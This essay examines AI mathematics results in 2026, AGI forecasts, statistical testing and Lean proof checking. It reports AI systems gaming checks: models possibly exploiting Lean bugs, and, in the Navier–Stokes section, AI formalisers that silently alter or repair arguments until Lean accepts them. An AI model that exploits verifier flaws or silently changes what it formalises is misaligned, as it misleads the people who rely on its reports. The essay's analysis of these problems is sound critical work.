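Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that solving mathematics does require general intelligence. As BusinessToday's *'Superintelligence is...'* summarises his reasoning, OpenAI's o3 began to do extremely well in December 2024 on the AIME, whose hardest problems demand more thinking than day-to-day engineering, coding or business. Over the next two years, he says, researchers supplied the field knowledge and practical skills that models lacked, and the models came close to solving coding. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Wang says that a "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in these areas. He thinks the Riemann proof shows that models can now handle problems harder than the hardest in nearly every other field, and that they still need know-how,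 "plumbing" and experiments.

This account assumes that problems in all fields lie on one scale of difficulty, so that a machine that can solve the hardest can solve the rest once it has the facts. Ernest Davis's Lake Michigan example casts doubt on that assumption. Wang's history doesn't show that skill in mathematics transfers to other work. Coding improved after mathematics did, but programs can be tested automatically, so companies could train models on coding directly. Measuring transfer would require an experiment that Wang doesn't offer, in which researchers give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics alone and compare it on other work with a copy that didn't get that training.

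Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts, more narrowly, that the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in which he includes improving AI itself. On that last point, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Even if METR is right, the models doing this research had extensive training in coding as well as mathematics, so the speed-up can't be credited to mathematical skill alone.

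The clearest signs of carry-over from mathematics are in subjects close to it. The Russian edition of *Inc.* reports two physics results obtained with GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used it to develop a mathematical approach to quantising gravity, and Nathaniel Craig used it to propose a way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists are still debating the gravity paper, and Craig says his proposal needs more research before anyone can use it. Physicists do this kind of theoretical work largely with equations. The article notes that AI cannot shorten the time a real experiment takes in physics, chemistry or biology.

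### Solving problems and posing them

Mathematicians have to decide what to work on. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers of First Proof, told Johnson that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling conjectures out of a box and trying to prove them. She says a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but it probably isn't an interesting question. Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, says that when he works on a problem, it is part of a wider programme, whereas the models "don't have broader agendas".

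Inventing concepts is a further step. Somebody had to come up with a mathematical notion of probability before anyone could prove a theorem about it. Proving a given statement, however difficult, is a different kind of task, because the statement already fixes what counts as success. In subjects with well-developed rules for manipulating symbols, a machine can also get a long way by trying combinations of known steps. "New mathematics" covers everything from a slightly better bound to a new branch of the subject, so finding better bounds is weak evidence that a machine is close to creating a new branch.

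Before the proofs of 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that he would change his mind if a model made an interesting new definition, conjectured some new phenomenon, developed a theory, or used a technique with no real precursor in the literature. Claude's chain of theta lifts may meet the last condition, but mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can tell.

So far, the proof has taught mathematicians little. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao comparing the achievement to strip-mining, which yields the fruits but leaves the landscape barren. The article also cites William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by filling a quota of theorems. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł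 of New York University similarly complains that the proof does not answer "why?", which he considers the object of mathematics.

OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication is another example, since outsiders had to point out the importance of the circuit bound in it. Finding a result and recognising its importance seem to be separate abilities, at least as companies currently use these models.

None of this counts against the forecast about mathematics, but it does count against calling the machine an AGI, because a researcher's work includes choosing questions. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (November 2026) still described people as setting the agenda, supplying the initial strategies and interpreting the results.

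This division of labour may not last. Companies have had little reason to train models to pose questions, because no program can score how interesting a question is. Litt himself is unsure that inventing a technique differs much from applying one. He suggests that a new technique may be a hundred old ones combined over a long time, and that the seemingly mystical side of mathematics may be a way of compressing many ideas into a form people can understand.

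### The advantage of checkable answers

Mathematics also differs from most work because a machine can often check whether its answer is right. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will be able to solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Reinforcement learning needs a clear reward and many attempts, but a wedding planner gets one attempt, finds out months later how it went, and may never learn which decision caused a problem.

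Automatic checking also lets a model be useful even if it rarely succeeds. OpenAI says its model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted for the October release. When Lean can verify the successes, the failures waste little besides computation. But a law firm could not use an assistant that got 6% of its contracts right, because a lawyer would have to read all of them to find the good ones.

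Before 2026, sceptics argued that even high scores on FrontierMath would be little evidence that a model could do original research, because models had passed professional exams for years without being able to do the jobs. Others replied that FrontierMath's problems resemble research much more closely than a bar exam resembles legal practice. They added that if only original research counted as evidence, nobody could predict that models would become able to do it.

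The sceptics were wrong about mathematics. In little over a year, models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them, and original results came during the same period. But the sceptics also argued that a breakthrough in mathematics might change only mathematics, much as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed one part of biology, and that argument has held up better. Yudkowsky and the sceptics agree that progress depends on having checkable answers, and disagree mainly about how much of the world's work can be checked easily.

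### Uneven abilities

Litt thinks that AI's abilities could stay uneven for a long time, even within mathematics. He sees mathematical talent as many different abilities rather than a single quantity. He has proved theorems that mathematicians he considers much better than himself have not, because he thinks differently from them. Even a mathematician as strong as Maxim Kontsevich, a Fields medallist, leaves problems for others to solve. Litt suggests thinking of a model as one more mathematician, with its own strengths and weaknesses. There are only a few leading models, and they tend to solve the same problems, so together they solve a narrower range of problems than a similar number of people would.

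He also saw little carry-over between branches of mathematics. Models made real attempts at questions in combinatorics, but in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for the statement in the literature and went one or two steps further, although a graduate student with the same knowledge could have done much more. Models also could not become familiar with a new mathematical object by playing with it for months, as people do. They could read a paper about it, but they needed retraining to absorb the subject properly, which is extremely expensive.

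Some of the details have held up poorly. Litt named number theory as a weak area, but several of the most striking results of 2026 were in number theory or used it, so a particular weakness can evidently disappear within months. He also predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem may contradict this, though the Riemann proof doesn't, because Alpöge steered it. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August that Litt had conceded his bet about *Annals* papers.

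His general point has held up better. In March 2025 Litt joked on Twitter about a person who thinks that AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but that Apple won't deliver a Siri powered by a language model until 2027, a combination he meant to sound absurd. Twenty months later the hypothesis had been proved, and Zvi judged that Siri technically had a language model, supplied by Google, but was not good.

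### Mathematics scores and ordinary research tasks

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does tasks set by their own staff. Naam uses these data to estimate a time horizon, meaning how long a person would take to do the tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

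Estimates from benchmarks are far longer. On METR's test tasks, mostly in software, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success in early 2026. Extending METR's trend to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as on OpenAI's real tasks, and roughly six hours, 41 times as long as on Google's.

Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. Staff may also keep the easy tasks for themselves or give AI the ones they are stuck on, so the figures depend on how these companies use AI as well as on what it can do.

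Even so, the contrast with mathematics is large. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on problems that would take a specialist a long time, while AI fails one in five 16-minute tasks at the same company. The comparison is loose because Naam's figures are not tied to one model, and because a FrontierMath problem, unlike most requests from a colleague, includes everything the solver needs to know.

These figures also bear on a prediction by Litt, who told Epoch AI that nothing about mathematics was special and that he expected high-quality research from models once they could do software projects that take people six months. Models produced the research before they could do such projects. That counts against his view that mathematics is like other work, but it supports his view that AI's abilities are uneven.

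### What experts forecast for AGI

Forecasts for AGI differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters define it differently. Lee (2026) compares several in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a demanding definition and gave a median date of 2050. The AI Futures Project forecasts something narrower, an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, expects that in 2028.

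Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his own estimate after the results of late November, according to *Inc.*

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What counts as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | Beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |
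| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | Does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for | 22% say it exists; another 24% expect it within two years |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | No definition | 2027 |
| Shane Legg | Late 2026 | Not stated | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |

In this small survey, about 66% of the researchers thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% thought that it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have held both views. These researchers had short timelines but thought that AGI required more than extending current methods.

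Recent forecasting errors are a reason to bring the later dates forward. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters also gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Tao suggested 2050 as the date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about a month before the proof appeared.

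How much the mathematics should change a forecast for AGI depends on whether the skill carries over to other work. Legg's change from 50% to 65% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.9. If the November results were his only reason, he was treating them as nearly twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. Someone who thinks that AI will excel only where answers are easy to check should change their estimate less, because the expert panel's definition covers 90% of non-physical work, much of which no program can check.

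## How such a claim should be tested

Each existing score covers one kind of problem, and the rules on tools, spending and grading differ between tests, so the scores can't be combined to show whether a machine solves "most" problems. A test of the whole claim needs one set of rules, and the testers should publish them before they run any model.

Epoch AI did something similar for its Open Problems set, listing in advance the circumstances that would make an AI solution less impressive so that it would not later be accused of changing its standards. They include human help, an earlier result that supplies most of the solution, a brute-force search on a supercomputer, a faulty checking program, and a set of problems that happens to suit machines. A test of the forecast has to account for all five.

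### Choosing the problems

The testers first need a list of problems to draw from. They could include any problem that a person published before a fixed date and that can be stated in half a page, assuming standard definitions. The testers then sort the problems into classes, such as exercises, olympiad problems and open problems, and draw at random within each class so that nobody can pick problems that favor or disadvantage a particular model. For exercises, they could draw a textbook from school and university reading lists and then draw an exercise from it.

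Open problems are harder to sample fairly. Epoch AI would have liked a random sample of all unsolved problems, but it also wanted a program to check every solution, so it chose problems whose solution is a concrete object or a method of constructing one. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular, rare kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly check a candidate, but no known search method can find one. Epoch AI admits that this choice favours concrete problems over those that need a new theory, so success on them might not carry over to the rest of mathematics.

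Some open problems also have no solution as posed. Epoch AI asked mathematicians for problems with at least an 80% chance of being solvable, though many were unsure of their estimates. If only 80 of 100 problems have solutions, a system that solves 60 has solved three quarters of the solvable ones. A test of the forecast can avoid this difficulty by accepting a proof that no solution exists. It should also include false statements, since people pose those too, and give credit for them only when the system shows they are false.

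Testers can keep solutions out of the training data by freezing the model before they choose the problems. This is easy for olympiads, which produce new problems every year. Most textbook exercises are already online, so the testers would have to commission new ones in the same style. Comparing the scores on old and new exercises would roughly show how much the model relies on memory.

Open problems have no published solutions to memorise, except any that everyone has overlooked. But once someone publishes a solution, later models can look it up. Epoch AI therefore removes solved problems from its set and accepts that the set will never produce a score for comparing models. To compare models, testers have to run them all on the same list at about the same time, without web access.

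### Tools, budgets and graders

The forecast is about a system that works through text, so each model should be tested twice, once with no tools and once with code and Lean. The test with tools also needs a limit on how much ordinary computing can be used. Epoch AI warns that a model could suggest a search and a company could then run it on a supercomputer for a month. This would solve the problem with less mathematical insight than the problem's author expected.

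Budgets should differ between classes of problems, because nobody would pay as much for a homework answer as for a proof of an old conjecture. Each budget could be what a qualified person would charge for the same work. A system may write any number of drafts within its budget, but it should submit only one. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, as pass@k does, would be too generous unless the system can run Lean on its own drafts and discard the failures.

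A program can grade numerical answers. For proofs in prose, the testers need mathematicians who do not work for the company and do not know whether a person or a machine wrote each proof. The testers should also include some proofs with known errors, to measure how often the graders miss the errors.

### Three calculations with invented figures

Suppose that a system solves 980 of 1,000 exercises, 90 of 100 olympiad problems and 6 of 100 open problems (all figures here and in the table are invented). Pooling all the problems gives 1,076 out of 1,200, or about 90%. Averaging the three success rates gives (98 + 90 + 6) / 3, or about 65%. The table adds two other weightings, one for a list with 10,000 open problems and one based on a guess about how often people ask each kind of question.

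| Weighting | Exercises | Olympiad problems | Open problems | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sampled problem counts equally | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 90% |
| Every class counts equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 65% |
| The list has 10,000 open problems | 9.0% | 0.9% | 90.1% | 15% |
| By how often people ask | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 98% |

The system is equally good in all four rows. The forecast does not specify a weighting, so no weighting is correct. Even the average over classes is arbitrary, since it gives a third of the weight to olympiad problems, which few people attempt. If the total included only exercises and open problems, this system would solve most of it as long as open problems made up less than about 52%. Testers should publish the success rate for each class so that readers can apply their own weights.

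The second calculation concerns the size of the sample. Suppose that a system solves 285 of 300 exercises, or 95%. Its success rate on all exercises of that kind could be a little higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range. If the system solves a share p of n problems, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 92% to 97%, which is precise enough to conclude that the system solves most such exercises. Near the 50% line, 300 problems leave a margin of nearly six points either way, and it takes about 2,400 to tell 52% from 50%.

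Real tests on open problems are much smaller. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 conjectures in its first attempts, and several other models solved none. If the 68 were a random sample, which they were not, the interval for the success rate would be about 1% to 10% for Astra and 0% to 5% for each of the others. These intervals overlap, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would rank on other open problems. Extra attempts at the same problems do little to narrow the intervals, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

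The third calculation corrects for the grader's errors. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, and accepts 60% of a system's answers. If the system solved a fraction p of the problems, the grader accepts p + 0.2(1 − p) of its answers. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives p = 0.5, so the system solved only half the problems.

Correcting a reported score requires knowing what share of wrong answers the grader accepts. If the reported score is 60%, the true rate is about 56% when the grader accepts a tenth of wrong answers, but about 43% when it accepts three tenths. The same score could therefore mean that the system solved most of the problems or fewer than half. The distortion is worse when few answers are right, as with Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems. If a system solved 6% of open problems and the grader accepted a fifth of its wrong answers, it would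 appear to have solved about 25%, and three quarters of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

### What Lean checks

Nobody can read a proof of several million lines, so a program has to check it. Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying that software works as intended. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the axioms. If it passes, a proof from an unreliable model is as good as one from a Fields medallist.

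The guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean. If a translator gets the statement wrong, a valid proof establishes something else. For example, the claim that n − 5 is never negative when n is 0, 1, 2 and so on is false, since n = 3 gives −2. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. A translator who overlooks this turns a false claim into one that Lean can prove. Conditions that nothing can meet cause a similar problem. For instance, one can prove anything about even primes greater than 2, because there are none.

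Code can also look like a proof without being one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists checks for authors to make: the code is in a properly formatted repository and compiles without errors, the compiler actually processes the file with the main theorem, and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. The last check also catches the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap in a proof and still compile it.

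Lean has had bugs. Epoch AI decided against using it for the Open Problems set, partly because models might exploit such bugs and partly because Lean's library did not yet cover many areas of mathematics. It later used Lean for the test on Bloom's conjectures. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

On 10 October 2026, four days after OpenAI released its hundreds of results, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The work this takes depends on the problem. The Lean statement for the result on the zeta function is only nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for cheating.

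AI translation of mathematics improved quickly during 2026. In May, Meta claimed in a paper to have translated 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the paper was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. Human referees also miss errors. When the startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

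### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as a paper and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalization of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives two detailed examples of where the paper and the Lean proof differ.

In the first, the paper and the Lean code both bound the first m derivatives of a function using bounds on the derivatives of another function. The paper needs bounds on m + 4 of those derivatives and the Lean code needs m + 5, so the Lean result is slightly weaker. The difference comes from a sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid. In the paper, the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the distance from the centre, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. In the Lean proof, they shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

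The second example is a bound on a term involving pressure. The paper cites a theorem from the literature, but the Lean proof does not use that theorem and reaches a different bound. The new bound contains a quantity that does not appear in the paper's, so the two are hard to compare.

Such differences arise from how AI systems translate proofs. The system writes Lean code using the paper as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. Lean does not compare the code with the paper, so the system can repair a mistake or switch to another argument without anyone noticing.

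Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. They told GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the code might have thought the original argument was sound.

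Translating the Lean proof back into prose does not help, because somebody then has to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. But their result concerns the worst case, and careful translators can still translate particular papers correctly.

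None of this shows that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof also passed checkers that community members had built themselves. According to the article, mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answers the original question, which no checker can determine.

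A Lean proof of the right statement is enough for the forecast, but a mathematician who wants to build on the paper's intermediate results still needs referees to read the paper.

### Certifying the Riemann proof

The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November 2026, the day after he released it. They applied four criteria from a blog post of 12 November, so they did not devise the criteria to suit this proof.

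They first checked the statement. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. Experts in both Lean and number theory had examined this version. Alpöge therefore had to prove a statement that other people had written.

Next, they compiled the code. The Lean community says dozens of people did this without errors and got the same file of raw proof steps. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) puts the library at 175,187 modules.

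They then confirmed that the code proves the right statement. In a library of 17 million lines, an author could redefine a term somewhere and prove something easier. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared the statement in that file with Alpöge's theorem and found them identical.

Finally, they ran several independent checkers on the exported proof steps rather than the original files, which could in principle contain malicious code that interferes with a checker. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Another, nanoda, is written in the programming language Rust.

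Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. Unwire.hk reports that the proof's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, several checkers had accepted the whole proof by the time Sutherland updated the log on 22 November, but some full rechecks were still running. The checks also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

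Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper, so a mismatch like the one in the Navier–Stokes case could not occur here. Mint (2026) reports that he released a four-page note with the code, and that his work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since drafted an explanation. Mathematicians will have to check any such explanation against the code, because Lean has certified only the code.

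The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Anyone testing a five-year forecast should therefore specify whether a proof counts from its release, its certification or its acceptance by an institution, because these dates can be years apart.

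### Errors in the test itself

Sometimes the answer key is wrong, and a model's correct answer is marked as incorrect. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026. If all of those errors had been wrong answers in the key, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the original set. Other errors do less harm, such as vague wording that most solvers interpret as the author intended.

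Corrections can also introduce a bias. Testers tend to recheck the problems that strong models fail, which uncovers wrong answers in the key. They are less likely to recheck the problems that models solve, though some of these may have a flaw that makes them too easy. Correcting only the failed problems therefore raises scores. Testers should also recheck a random sample of the solved problems, and rerun older models on the corrected set before comparing them with newer ones.

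Programs that check solutions to open problems can have similar faults. Epoch AI warns that such a program may accept an answer that falls short of what the mathematician who posed the problem had in mind. It has promised to report any such cases and fix the programs where it can.

### Questions for an announcement

Most news about AI and mathematics comes from companies' announcements, which rarely follow a procedure like this. Readers can still ask how many problems the system failed to solve. For its October release, OpenAI published the number of problems attempted, so readers could work out a success rate. Epoch AI requires companies that buy access to its checking programs to report any success, but readers also need to know about the failures.

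Publishing the prompts and costs would also help to test the claim. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. OpenAI estimated the average amount of computation, but an average can hide a few very expensive results. The cost of each result would be more useful, with the cost of failed attempts listed separately. If a system solves one problem in ten at $300 per attempt, each solution costs $3,000 on average.

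It is hard to judge how much humans helped from general descriptions. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, while Sutherland calls the result "a human triumph". Sutherland is partly crediting the people who built Lean and language models, so the two are not really disagreeing. A dated record of who chose the approach, who suggested each key step and who corrected mistakes would be more informative than either remark.

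Outsiders should also be able to check the result. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that the companies' secrecy makes needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress. Hindustan Times cites OpenAI's unpublished Yang–Mills proof as an example. OpenAI says it has consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release results, and has promised better citations and explanations.

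Dozens of people have compiled the Riemann proof, but menow.fr points out that nobody has published a procedure an outsider could use to get Claude to find it again. For a claim about what AI can do, reproducing the discovery matters more than rechecking the proof. Researchers could give one copy of the model only the problem statement and another copy both the statement and Alpöge's chosen approach, with the same budget for each. They would need a version trained before the proof came out, because later models may have learned from it.
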